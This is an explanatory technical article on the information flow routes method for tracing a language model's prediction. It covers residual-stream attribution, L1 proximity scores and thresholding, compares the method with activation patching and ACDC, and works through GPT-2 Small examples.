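# Information Flow Routes: Tracing a Language Model's Prediction by Thresholding Contributions to the Residual Stream

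## What is being traced when a language model predicts a word?

Information flow routes are a way to explain a single prediction by a language model. The method starts from the model's final internal state, works backwards through the layers, and keeps only the connections whose contribution exceeds a set threshold. This leaves a small graph running from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. Ferrando and Voita (2024) introduced the method in *Information Flow Routes*. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained neural networks.

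Most people would continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 Small. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and interpretability researchers still use it because it is small enough to analyze in detail. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made sentences of this kind a standard test case, called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gave the correct name an average probability of 49%.

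### From tokens to a running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 splits the prompt into 14 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Rarer words take more than one token, and "Colosseum" takes four in one of the Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model computes an embedding for each token by looking up a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and adding a second vector that encodes the token's position.

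The embeddings then pass through 12 layers. Each layer holds an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block computes a new vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave this running total the name residual stream: at any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. The prompt has 14 such streams side by side, one per token. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ does this:

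$$x_i^{lA} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \mathrm{Attn}_l^h\left(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{lA} + \mathrm{FFN}_l\left(x_i^{lA}\right)$$

The first line is the attention block, which in GPT-2 Small consists of 12 attention heads working in parallel. A head assigns a weight to every position up to and including the current one, multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the weighted results. The weights determine which positions the information comes from, and the matrix separately determines what information is passed on. Heads are the only parts of the model that carry information from one position to another, and they carry it only forwards, so the stream at the first "John" cannot contain anything about the store. The stream at the final "to" can draw on the whole sentence, which is necessary because the word "to" by itself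 favours no particular name.

The second line is the feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and then multiplies by another matrix.

The equations leave out layer normalisation. Before each block, the model copies the stream, leaving the original unchanged. It subtracts the mean of the copy's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. This complicates tracing because the divisor depends on the whole stream, so the effect of one vector added to the stream is no longer strictly separate from the effects of the others. To avoid this, Ferrando and Voita treat the standard deviation from the run being traced as a constant, which makes the step linear.

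After layer 12, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* uses a prompt similar to the running one, but with the two names at the start swapped and milk in place of the drink. It shows GPT-2 Small giving " Mary" a probability of 70%, and " the" and " John" less than 5% each. The model makes a prediction like this at every position, but only the one at the final "to" matters here.

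Because every block adds its output, the vector behind that prediction can be broken down exactly. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of every head and feed-forward block. For GPT-2 Small that makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 vectors, ignoring constant bias terms. This breakdown is useful but goes only one level deep. If one of the 144 heads supplied most of the push towards "Mary", it did so by copying from the stream at "Mary". That stream was itself a sum of earlier outputs, so explaining the prediction means breaking down those earlier sums too.

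### The same computation as a graph

Ferrando and Voita draw the computation as a graph that makes this possible. Each token has one node after every attention block and one after every feed-forward block. With the embeddings at the bottom, that comes to 25 nodes per token and 350 for the prompt. The edges are the operations that carry information into a node:

- Attention edges run into each post-attention node from the token's own position and from every earlier one. Each edge bundles what the 12 heads carry between those two positions.
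- A feed-forward edge runs from the post-attention node to the node above it.
- Residual edges carry the existing vector upwards unchanged, one past the attention block and one past the feed-forward block.

The attention edges make the graph unwieldy. Each position can receive information from itself and every earlier position, which gives 105 pairs for this 14-token prompt. Each of the 144 heads connects every pair, so a single run involves 15,120 attention connections. In the top layer, only connections into the last position can affect the prediction after "to", and removing the others leaves 14,028. The number of connections grows with roughly the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens would have about 72 million.

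All of these connections are active in every run, since softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. But presumably only a few of them contribute much to any one prediction, and those are the ones needed to explain why the model chose "Mary".

### Circuits and activation patching

Before 2024, the usual way to find the important part of a model was to look for a circuit, which Wang and colleagues define as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit for sentences like the running prompt has 26 attention heads and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Its main path has three stages. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the final "to", a second group uses this signal to make later heads attend less to "John". Those later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the stream that produces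 the prediction.

Attention weights alone would not have established this, so the researchers intervened on the model. The basic technique is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation (any vector the model computes along the way) with the corresponding one from a different input. It needs a second prompt, for example "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out "Mary" as the answer. An experiment on one head then goes as follows:

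1. Run the model on the altered prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the output of the chosen head with the value saved in step 1, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Compare the two results on the original prompt. If the lead of "Mary" shrinks, the head was carrying something that the prediction depended on and that differs between the prompts.

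That takes three forward passes, which are complete runs of the model from input to output. The first two can be reused, so each additional test takes one more. Patching every head at every position of the running prompt would take 2,016 patched runs. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know which heads act directly on which others, so they devised path patching. Each measurement takes four passes, and they averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

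Patching can also go in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the altered one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. The version above tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

The altered prompt is an instance of a contrastive template, a sentence pattern that researchers write to supply the replacement activations. It does more than make the experiment possible, because patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several alterations for this task. Applied to the running prompt, three of them look like this:

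| Names in the altered prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer becomes "John", the second name | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer becomes "John", still the first name | The identity of the indirect object but not its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on the repetition |

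Suppose a head detects only that a person's name should come next. It would behave in much the same way under all of these alterations, so it would appear unimportant under patching, even though the model could hardly predict "Mary" without that information. Excluding such generic components is useful for isolating the mechanism that handles repeated names, but it is a flaw if the goal is to find everything that went into the prediction.

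Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and tests the incoming edges one at a time. For each edge, it substitutes the activation from the altered prompt, runs the model, and measures how far the predicted probabilities move. If they move by less than a threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. It then repeats the procedure on the components that remain connected. The graph differs from Ferrando and Voita's. Its nodes are the heads and feed-forward blocks themselves, usually without a separate copy for each token, and an edge links each component to every later one that can use its output. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 such edges. On a task about completing year ranges, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which earlier researchers had found by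 hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, notes that ACDC needs one forward pass per candidate edge. A person still has to write both sets of prompts.

### Scoring what one run already contains

An ordinary forward pass on the running prompt computes every vector that enters every sum in the graph. If these vectors are stored, one can measure afterward how much each contributes to each sum it enters, without changing the model. This is called attribution. Ferrando and Voita score an edge by how close its vector is to the sum it helps form, a measure they took from a 2022 method called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). Tracing starts at the top node of the prompt's final "to", keeps the incoming edges that score above the threshold, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats these steps down to the embeddings.

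Attribution differs from patching in what it measures as well as in how much computation it takes. Patching measures how the output changes when a component's contribution is changed, while attribution measures how large the contribution was in the original run. The output does not necessarily depend on a large contribution. But interventions can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying "Mary" only when the regular name mover heads are disabled, which makes the regular heads look less important than they are. Attribution does not change the model's computation, so it never triggers this compensation.

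Ferrando did the work as an intern at Meta AI, where Voita was a researcher, and they published it in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. They claim that their method has three advantages over patching. First, it works on any prediction, whereas patching works only on behaviours for which somebody has prepared suitable prompts. This allowed them to study a larger model, Llama 2, on ordinary web text, code and several languages. Second, it needs no contrastive template, so the result does not depend on a researcher's choice of altered prompt, though one can still compare the routes for two prompts. Third, it is about 100 times faster than ACDC.

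The third claim depends heavily on which method is used for comparison. ACDC is among the slowest ways to find a circuit, and gradient-based approximations to patching were already appearing around the same time. According to Ferrando and colleagues, one of these, edge attribution patching, scores every edge with two forward passes and one backward pass, so the compute it needs is far closer to that of information flow routes than to that of ACDC. It still needs the second prompt, though. Not needing templates is therefore the more substantial advantage, although it was no longer unique by 2026, since *CircuitKIT* includes two other methods that work from the original prompts alone.

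## How is the contribution of one connection scored?

Every node in the graph is a sum of vectors, each of which enters along one connection. To score a connection, we find the vector it carries and measure how much of the sum that vector accounts for. Finding the vector is easy for a feed-forward block, which adds a single vector to the stream. It takes more work for an attention block, because its 12 heads draw on up to 14 positions in the running example prompt, and the model's code adds all their contributions together before writing the result to the stream.

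### One vector per head and source token

In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream at each position is a vector of 768 numbers. A head normalises this vector and multiplies it by a value matrix $W_V^h$, which compresses it to 64 numbers. It does this for every position it can attend to and adds up the results, weighted by attention. The standard code then joins the outputs of all 12 heads end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix to produce a vector of 768 numbers.

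Cutting the output matrix into 12 slices, one per head, gives exactly the same total. Ferrando and Voita do this and merge each slice $W_O^h$ with the head's value matrix into a single matrix, $W_{OV}^h = W_V^h W_O^h$. The output of head $h$ at position $i$ then becomes a plain sum over source positions:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}^h \, f^h(x_j), \qquad f^h(x_j) = x_j L \, W_{OV}^h$$

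Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at the source position, written as a row vector, $L$ is a linear version of layer normalisation, and $\alpha_{i,j}^h$ is the attention weight. Each term in the sum is a vector of 768 numbers that one head moves from one position to another. Ferrando and Voita call the channel that carries it a sub-edge. The final "to" of the running prompt receives 12 × 14 = 168 such vectors in every layer. Adding them to the vector already in the stream gives the node above the attention block, which is therefore a sum of 169 vectors.

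The equation leaves out some bias terms that carry no information about the prompt. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so these biases contribute the same vector whatever the text is. Llama 2 has no biases in its attention matrices.

The matrix $L$ comes from the formula for layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scaling and shift. Only the division by $\sigma$ prevents the formula from splitting into a sum with one term for each part of the input, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and $\gamma$ multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor. With $\sigma$ fixed, everything except adding $\beta$ amounts to multiplying by a single matrix $L$. Llama 2 uses a variant that does not subtract the mean and divides by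 the root mean square, which can be held fixed in the same way.

This is exact for the run. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) proved in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that when each part of a sum is normalised with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the whole, the parts and $\beta$ add up exactly to the normalised total. But the result holds only for that run, because changing any part would also change $\sigma$.

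### What stays fixed

This calculation also treats the attention weights as constants, although the model computes them from the text. A head multiplies the stream at the receiving position by a query matrix and the stream at each source position by a key matrix. It takes the dot product of the two results, divides by 8 (the square root of 64), and applies the softmax. The sub-edges don't include these steps, so they show what a head moved given where it attended, but not why it attended there.

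In the running prompt, the name mover heads attend to "Mary" because a signal from earlier heads steers them away from "John". The score of the sub-edge from "Mary" to "to" doesn't include this signal's effect. The earlier heads can still enter the routes, because their output is part of the stream at "to" and the residual edges carry it upwards. But their score depends on how much of the stream their output makes up, not on how it changed the name movers' attention. In principle, a small vector could redirect a head's attention entirely and still score close to zero.

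The score has a similar gap for feed-forward blocks. A block may respond to one feature of its input and ignore the rest, but the score treats the block's output as one piece, and tracing continues from the input node as a whole. Importance then goes to whatever makes up most of the input, even if the block responded to something else.

### Proximity and importance

With every node written as a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, Ferrando and Voita score each vector by how close it lies to the total:

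$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The L1 distance between two vectors is the L1 length of their difference. A vector identical to the sum gets the highest possible proximity, $\lVert y \rVert_1$. Any vector whose distance from the sum is at least the length of the sum gets zero, including a vector of zeros. Dividing each proximity by their total gives shares that add up to one.

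For example, suppose that the vectors (4, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, 1) enter a node. Their sum is (4, 4), which has an L1 length of 8.

| Vector | Distance from (4, 4) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 6 | 0.75 |
| (1, 1) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| (−1, 1) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first two results look sensible. The third is odd, because the vector (−1, 1) changes the sum from (5, 3) to (4, 4) and supplies a quarter of the second coordinate. It scores zero because it subtracts as much from the first coordinate as it adds to the second.

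### The formula one coordinate at a time

Both lengths in the proximity formula are sums over coordinates, so one can work out what each coordinate adds to the score before the cutoff at zero:

$$|y_k| - |z_k - y_k| = \begin{cases} |z_k| & \text{same sign as } y_k \text{, and no larger} \\ 2|y_k| - |z_k| & \text{same sign as } y_k \text{, but larger} \\ -|z_k| & \text{opposite sign, or } y_k = 0 \end{cases}$$

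If a coordinate of the vector has the same sign as that coordinate of the sum and is no larger in size, it adds its full size to the score. If it is larger, it adds the size of the sum's coordinate minus the excess, which is negative when the vector's coordinate is more than twice as large as the sum's. A coordinate with the opposite sign subtracts its full size.

As long as no vector overshoots, the scores before the cutoff add up to exactly $\lVert y \rVert_1$, because each coordinate of the sum is divided among the vectors that produced it. In that case, the measure assigns credit fairly. Its problems come from overshoots, the cutoff, and its dependence on the size of individual coordinates.

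When vectors cancel, they can all score zero. If (10, 10) and (−6, −6) enter a node, the sum is again (4, 4). The first vector overshoots by so much that its score before the cutoff is −4, and the second gets −12. Both proximities are therefore zero, and importance becomes zero divided by zero, so software that computes it needs a special rule. Such extreme cancellation may be rare, but milder cancellation tends to have a similar effect. If an early head writes the wrong name into the stream and a later one removes it, the later head's vector points against the stream and may well score zero, even though the model would have given a wrong answer without it. The score measures what a vector shares with the result, so it is poorly suited to finding components that remove something. A zero also does not distinguish a component that opposed the result from one that did nothing.

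The cutoff can also make a score depend on how finely one divides a block. If the vector (1, 1) from the example, with its importance of 0.25, is the sum of (3, 1) and (−2, 0), which two heads moved from the same token, then scoring the heads separately gives proximities of 4 and 0, because the cutoff sets the second head's negative score to 0. The total proximity for the node rises from 8 to 10, and the two heads' combined share rises from 0.25 to 0.4, although the model hasn't changed. Dividing a block can also lower its score when one part overshoots the node's sum. If that sum is 4, a single vector of 4 scores 4, but if it is split into 6 and −2, the parts score 2 and 0.

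The L1 length also depends on the choice of axes. If one turns the axes of the example by 45 degrees, the three vectors keep their Euclidean lengths and the angles between them, but their importances change from 0.75, 0.25 and 0 to 0.67, 0.33 and 0. In a model like Llama 2, one can rotate the entire residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it so that the predictions stay the same, yet the importance scores would differ. Engineers rotate models this way to make them easier to compress, with methods such as QuaRot and SpinQuant, which Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) list in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*.

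### Combining heads, and comparing them with feed-forward blocks

The importance of an attention edge is the sum of the importances of its sub-edges, and the edge from a position to itself also includes the residual connection:

$$e_{i,j} = \sum_{h} e_{i,j}^h \quad (j \ne i), \qquad e_{i,i} = \sum_{h} e_{i,i}^h + e_i^{\mathrm{res}}$$

Each $e_{i,j}^h$ is the importance of one sub-edge at the node above the attention block, and $e_i^{\mathrm{res}}$ is the importance of the vector that was already in the stream. In the running prompt, the importance of the edge from "Mary" to the final "to" is the sum of 12 importances, one for each head. All 169 importances at that node add up to one. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita removed weak sub-edges and rescaled the rest before summing, but found that this made no significant difference.

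The residual term usually makes up most of the total. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much of each attention block's output came from other tokens in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. Attention weights alone would suggest 97%. After accounting for the sizes of the vectors, the residual connection and the normalisation, they found 19% for BERT and 16% for RoBERTa, a related model. They compared lengths, not L1 distances, so these numbers give only an idea of the scale for the routes. If 19% of the node above the final "to" came from other tokens, and this share were spread evenly over the 156 sub-edges from the other 13 positions, each sub-edge would contribute about 0.001.

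Far fewer vectors enter the node above a feed-forward block than the node above an attention block. There are only two, the block's output and the existing stream, and the whole importance is divided between them. Ferrando and Voita found that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads, which they attribute to splitting up the attention block while leaving the feed-forward block whole. They suggest that one could set separate thresholds for the two kinds of edge, but they did not try it.

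The feed-forward block could also be split up. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues write its output as a sum of one vector per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per block, so most pieces would presumably be tiny. If a feed-forward block scores 0.3 and a head scores 0.02, the block does not necessarily contribute 15 times as much, because the two scores are shares of different sums and the block is a much larger unit than the head.

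### The score concerns a representation, not a word

The formula does not refer to "Mary". Tracing starts from the final representation, which the model uses to score every word in its vocabulary, so the importances would be the same if one wanted to know why "John" came second or why "the" got any probability.

Direct logit attribution, unlike this importance score, depends on the word. It multiplies a component's output by the word's column of the unembedding matrix, which gives the number of points the component adds to that word's logit. The two measures can rank the same vectors in opposite orders. Suppose the node (4, 4) from the example were the final representation, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" were twice the second coordinate minus the first. "Mary" would then lead by 4 points. The vector (4, 2), with an importance of 0.75, contributes 0 of these points, (1, 1) contributes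 1, and (−1, 1), with an importance of zero, contributes 3.

I chose these numbers for illustration, and a real representation has hundreds of coordinates, but the same thing can happen there. Logit attribution has limits too, because it goes only one level deep and so misses heads that affect the answer through later heads. The importance score can be computed at every node, so it can be used to trace backwards through the layers, but it doesn't distinguish differences between representations that matter for the answer from those that don't.

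### From attention weights to distances

The score builds on a few earlier measures, each of which corrected a fault in the one before. Researchers at first treated attention weights as contributions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. They proposed measuring contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$.

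BERT's heads, for example, often put most of their attention on a separator token that carries no meaning. The vectors at these tokens were small, so this attention added little to the heads' output. The larger the weight, the smaller the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). Lengths also worked better than attention weights for matching German words to English words inside a translation model. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with lengths and 29.8% with weights. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) still uses this approach, ranking connections by attention weight times the length of the value vector.

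However, length does not measure direction, so a vector that points away from the sum counts as much as an equally long one that points towards it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaced length with distance from the sum. The routes take their formula from this method, called ALTI. In the models they studied, the outputs of an attention block all point in similar directions, while the vectors that enter it are much more spread out, so direction carries information that length misses. They used L1 distance, which does not square the coordinates as Euclidean length does, because a few coordinates in these models are far larger than the rest and squaring would give them even more weight.

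To test the choice, they deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. A larger fall means the method was better at finding words the model relied on. For BERT on a set of film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 with vector lengths, 0.300 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with L1 distance. The pattern was similar elsewhere, and L1 beat Euclidean distance in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. So most of the gain came from using distance instead of vector length, and choosing L1 over Euclidean distance added a little. All three models were relatives of BERT, and the tasks were sentiment classification and verb agreement. The experiment supports the formula but doesn't show that it works equally well in models that predict the next word.

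Ferrando and Voita also changed how the formula is used. They score each head separately, whereas ALTI adds up the heads first, so opposing vectors from the same token cancel before scoring. They also score the feed-forward blocks, which ALTI leaves out. Most importantly, ALTI multiplies the scores through all layers. If 0.3 of the representation of "to" comes from "John" in one layer, and 0.5 of the representation of "John" came from "Mary" in the layer below, that path contributes 0.15. ALTI adds up all such paths to get one score per input word. Ferrando and Voita use only the local scores and compare each with the threshold.

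Dropping the multiplication may have avoided a problem. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) tested attention rollout, the older method from which ALTI took the multiplication, on four recent models that predict the next word. The tests replaced individual words in the prompt and measured the effect on the answer. Rollout mostly ranked words by how early they came, regardless of where the relevant information was. This is likely because earlier words have many more paths to the answer. In a model with 28 layers, 28 paths lead to the answer from the token just before it, but about 3 × 10²⁷ lead there from a token 100 positions back. The tests used attention weights rather than ALTI scores, so the finding applies to the multiplication but not to the distance formula.

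They also found that when they replaced plain attention weights with a measure that includes the length of the value vectors, their method did about as well on artificial tasks and slightly worse on questions about Wikipedia text. A more careful local score therefore does not necessarily give a better account of what influenced the answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced another candidate, *Value Zeroing*, which covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward block. It did better than earlier scores in that paper's tests on models that read in both directions.

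### A few coordinates can dominate

L1 distance reduces the influence of very large coordinates but does not remove it, and language models have some extremely large ones. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that three of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2's final layer accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. A few coordinates also dominated Euclidean distance. Yet setting these coordinates to zero hardly changed the model's predictions. They did not test L1 distance, but large coordinates that barely affect predictions will distort it too, though less severely.

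Llama 2, the larger model that Ferrando and Voita studied, has a different kind of outlier. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in the 7-billion-parameter version, two fixed coordinates reach values in the hundreds or thousands, while the median is about 0.2. These large values occur only at the first token of a text and at the first period or line break. They appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

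L1 distance gives small coordinates more influence than Euclidean distance does, but one very large coordinate can still outweigh all the others combined. As a simplified example, suppose one of Llama 2's 4,096 coordinates is 2,622, the largest value that Sun and colleagues list, and all the others are 0.2. The large coordinate would make up 76% of the vector's L1 length and 99.998% of its squared Euclidean length.

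This helps to explain why Ferrando and Voita found that, at the first period of a text, almost every head and feed-forward block in Llama 2 scores close to zero, except in the first and last few layers. The residual connection receives nearly all the importance. The formula should produce this result if the sum consists mostly of two huge numbers that the residual connection carries upwards, because anything a head adds to the other coordinates is then a small share of the total. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also connects the two observations, and traces the huge values to the feed-forward and normalisation weights of one early layer.

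The model needs these coordinates, but their values are the same whatever the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, Llama 2's average accuracy on a group of standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set each of the four to its average over many texts, accuracy did not change. A high importance for the residual connection at such a token therefore mostly reflects a constant, and is only weak evidence of how the model processed that particular sentence.

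Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its typical spread. The division would fit easily into the importance formula, because it rescales the sum and its parts in the same way. Subtracting the average would require an extra term for the subtracted constant. The information flow routes method uses only L1 distance, without either step.

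How much this matters depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in a small Qwen2.5 model, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues found massive activations in 20 of 24 newer models, and the largest values ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in one version of Gemma 3. In 22 of the 24, the largest value was in the residual stream, where the method measures distance. An importance of 0.05 may therefore mean quite different things in different models.

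## How is the graph built, and what does the threshold change?

Once every connection has a score, building the graph is a short search. Ferrando and Voita set a threshold τ, which is the minimum importance an edge needs, and begin at a single node, the final representation of the token whose prediction they want to explain. From there the search works downwards:

1. List the edges that enter the current node, with their importances.
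2. Keep the edges that score above τ and discard the rest.
3. Move to the nodes that the kept edges come from.
4. Repeat these steps at each of those nodes, down to the embeddings.

Every edge crosses one block, so each round moves the search down one block, and GPT-2 Small takes 24 rounds. If several kept edges lead to the same node, the search visits that node only once. The search stops at a node if none of its incoming edges scores above τ, but this should be rare. A node above a feed-forward block has only two incoming edges, so one of them normally scores at least 0.5. At a node above an attention block, the residual connection usually scores far above any threshold in use.

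### A toy graph at two thresholds

In this example, a hypothetical two-layer model completes the three-token prompt "Paris is in" with "France". The table lists every node that can affect this prediction, with invented importances for the edges entering each node. As in Ferrando and Voita's graph, the attention edge from a token to itself includes the residual connection.

| Node | Incoming edges | Kept at τ = 0.10 | Kept at τ = 0.04 |
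|---|---|---|---|
| "in", top of layer 2 | feed-forward 0.30, residual 0.70 | both | both |
| "in", after attention in layer 2 | "in" 0.80, "Paris" 0.15, "is" 0.05 | "in", "Paris" | all three |
| "in", top of layer 1 | feed-forward 0.40, residual 0.60 | both | both |
| "Paris", top of layer 1 | feed-forward 0.65, residual 0.35 | both | both |
| "is", top of layer 1 | feed-forward 0.45, residual 0.55 | not reached | both |
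| "in", after attention in layer 1 | "in" 0.88, "is" 0.09, "Paris" 0.03 | "in" | "in", "is" |
| "Paris", after attention in layer 1 | "Paris" 1.00 | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| "is", after attention in layer 1 | "is" 0.92, "Paris" 0.08 | not reached | both |

At τ = 0.10, the search keeps both edges into the top node and moves down to the node after attention in layer 2. There it keeps the edges from "in" and "Paris" and drops the one from "is". It then follows those two tokens to their embeddings. The resulting graph has 10 of the 17 edges and doesn't include "is". It gives a simple account of the prediction, in which layer 1 processes "Paris" on its own and the attention heads in layer 2 copy the result to "in".

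At τ = 0.04 the graph has 16 edges, and the only one missing is the edge from "Paris" to "in" in layer 1. Most of the growth happens once τ falls below 0.05, when the weak edge from "is" in layer 2 enters the graph. The search can then reach "is", which adds four more edges. Three of those four score 0.45, 0.55 and 0.92, and were missing at the higher threshold only because no kept edge led to them. An edge therefore appears in the graph only if its own score passes the threshold and an unbroken chain of kept edges connects it to the prediction.

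Lowering τ can only add edges, so the graph at a high threshold is always part of the graph at a lower one. But the graph can grow very unevenly, because one additional edge may add a whole token to it.

### Cutting before or after adding up the heads

In this general form of the algorithm, the search compares the score of each whole attention edge with τ. In their experiments, Ferrando and Voita applied τ to the sub-edges before rescaling and summing them. Rescaling can only raise the remaining scores, so every remaining edge passes the threshold, and only the cut on the sub-edges determines which edges are removed.

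The order matters when many heads each carry a little from the same token. Suppose the residual connection at a node scores 0.70, two sub-edges score 0.10 and 0.06, and another 14 score 0.01 each, including ten from "Mary". With τ at 0.04, the general algorithm adds the ten scores from "Mary" to get an edge with importance 0.10, and keeps it. The experimental version drops all 14 small sub-edges, so "Mary" disappears, and the three remaining scores rise to 0.81, 0.12 and 0.07. Since the choice made no significant difference in Ferrando and Voita's experiments, cases like this may be uncommon in the models and texts they used.

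### Why a single run is enough

The search needs only the original run of the model, because the importances depend only on vectors computed in that run, whereas ACDC has to rerun the model for every edge. The importances don't depend on τ, so one can try different thresholds on the same stored values. The original run also produces a prediction at every position of the prompt, and one can trace any of them from the same values.

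Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, list what their interactive program for viewing the routes takes from the forward pass:

- the residual stream before and after each block
- the vector that each block adds to the stream
- the attention weights, the output of each head, and the part of that output that comes from each token
- the activations of the feed-forward neurons, which the program needs only for its more detailed views

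The token-specific parts take up by far the most space. For the 14-token running prompt, GPT-2 Small has 15,120 of these vectors with 768 numbers each, or a manageable 12 million numbers or so. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads and a stream of 4,096 numbers, so for a text of 100 tokens the same vectors would contain 21 billion numbers, about three times as many as the model has parameters. Software does not have to store them all, because it can store the attention weights and the streams, about 32 million numbers here, and recompute the vectors for just the nodes that the search reaches.

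Ferrando and Voita report that their method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts like the running example, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC on a single GPU. They base their figure of a hundredfold speedup on these times. They took the 8 minutes from results reported by ACDC's developers, so the two methods may not have run on the same hardware. The outputs also differ, because ACDC finds one circuit for the whole batch, while Ferrando and Voita's method builds a separate graph for each prompt.

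### How much can pass the threshold

The importances entering a node add up to 1. If $m$ vectors each score above τ, their total is more than $m\tau$, so

$$m < \frac{1}{\tau}$$

At τ = 0.04, at most 24 vectors can pass at any node, and at τ = 0.01, at most 99 can. One of them is usually the vector already in the stream, and its high score leaves little for the others. If it scores 0.80, at most four vectors from the attention heads can pass at τ = 0.04 and at most 19 at τ = 0.01.

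This limit holds for any model and any text, even if the model's computation is spread evenly over thousands of connections. So a sparse graph is not evidence that the computation behind a prediction is sparse. To establish that, we would need separate evidence that the parts left out don't matter.

The number of vectors entering a node depends on the model and the text. For a node above an attention block, it is the number of heads times the token's position, plus one for the residual connection. If all these vectors contributed equally, each would have an importance of 1 divided by that number. This is the "even share" in the table, which also shows how many times larger the two thresholds are.

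| Model and position | Vectors entering the node | Even share | τ = 0.04 is larger by | τ = 0.01 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, position 15 | 181 | 0.0055 | 7 times | 2 times |
| GPT-2 Small, position 100 | 1,201 | 0.0008 | 48 times | 12 times |
| Llama 2-7B, position 15 | 481 | 0.0021 | 19 times | 5 times |
| Llama 2-7B, position 100 | 3,201 | 0.0003 | 128 times | 32 times |
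| Llama 2-7B, position 1,000 | 32,001 | 0.00003 | 1,280 times | 320 times |

Ferrando and Voita used a lower threshold for Llama 2 (0.01) than for GPT-2 Small (0.04), but relative to the even share, 0.01 is stricter for a 100-token text in Llama 2 than 0.04 is for a short prompt in GPT-2 Small. The same threshold also becomes stricter from left to right within a text, because more vectors enter the nodes at later positions. In GPT-2 Small, only 13 vectors enter the node at the first position, so their even share is 0.077 and an average vector would pass at 0.04.

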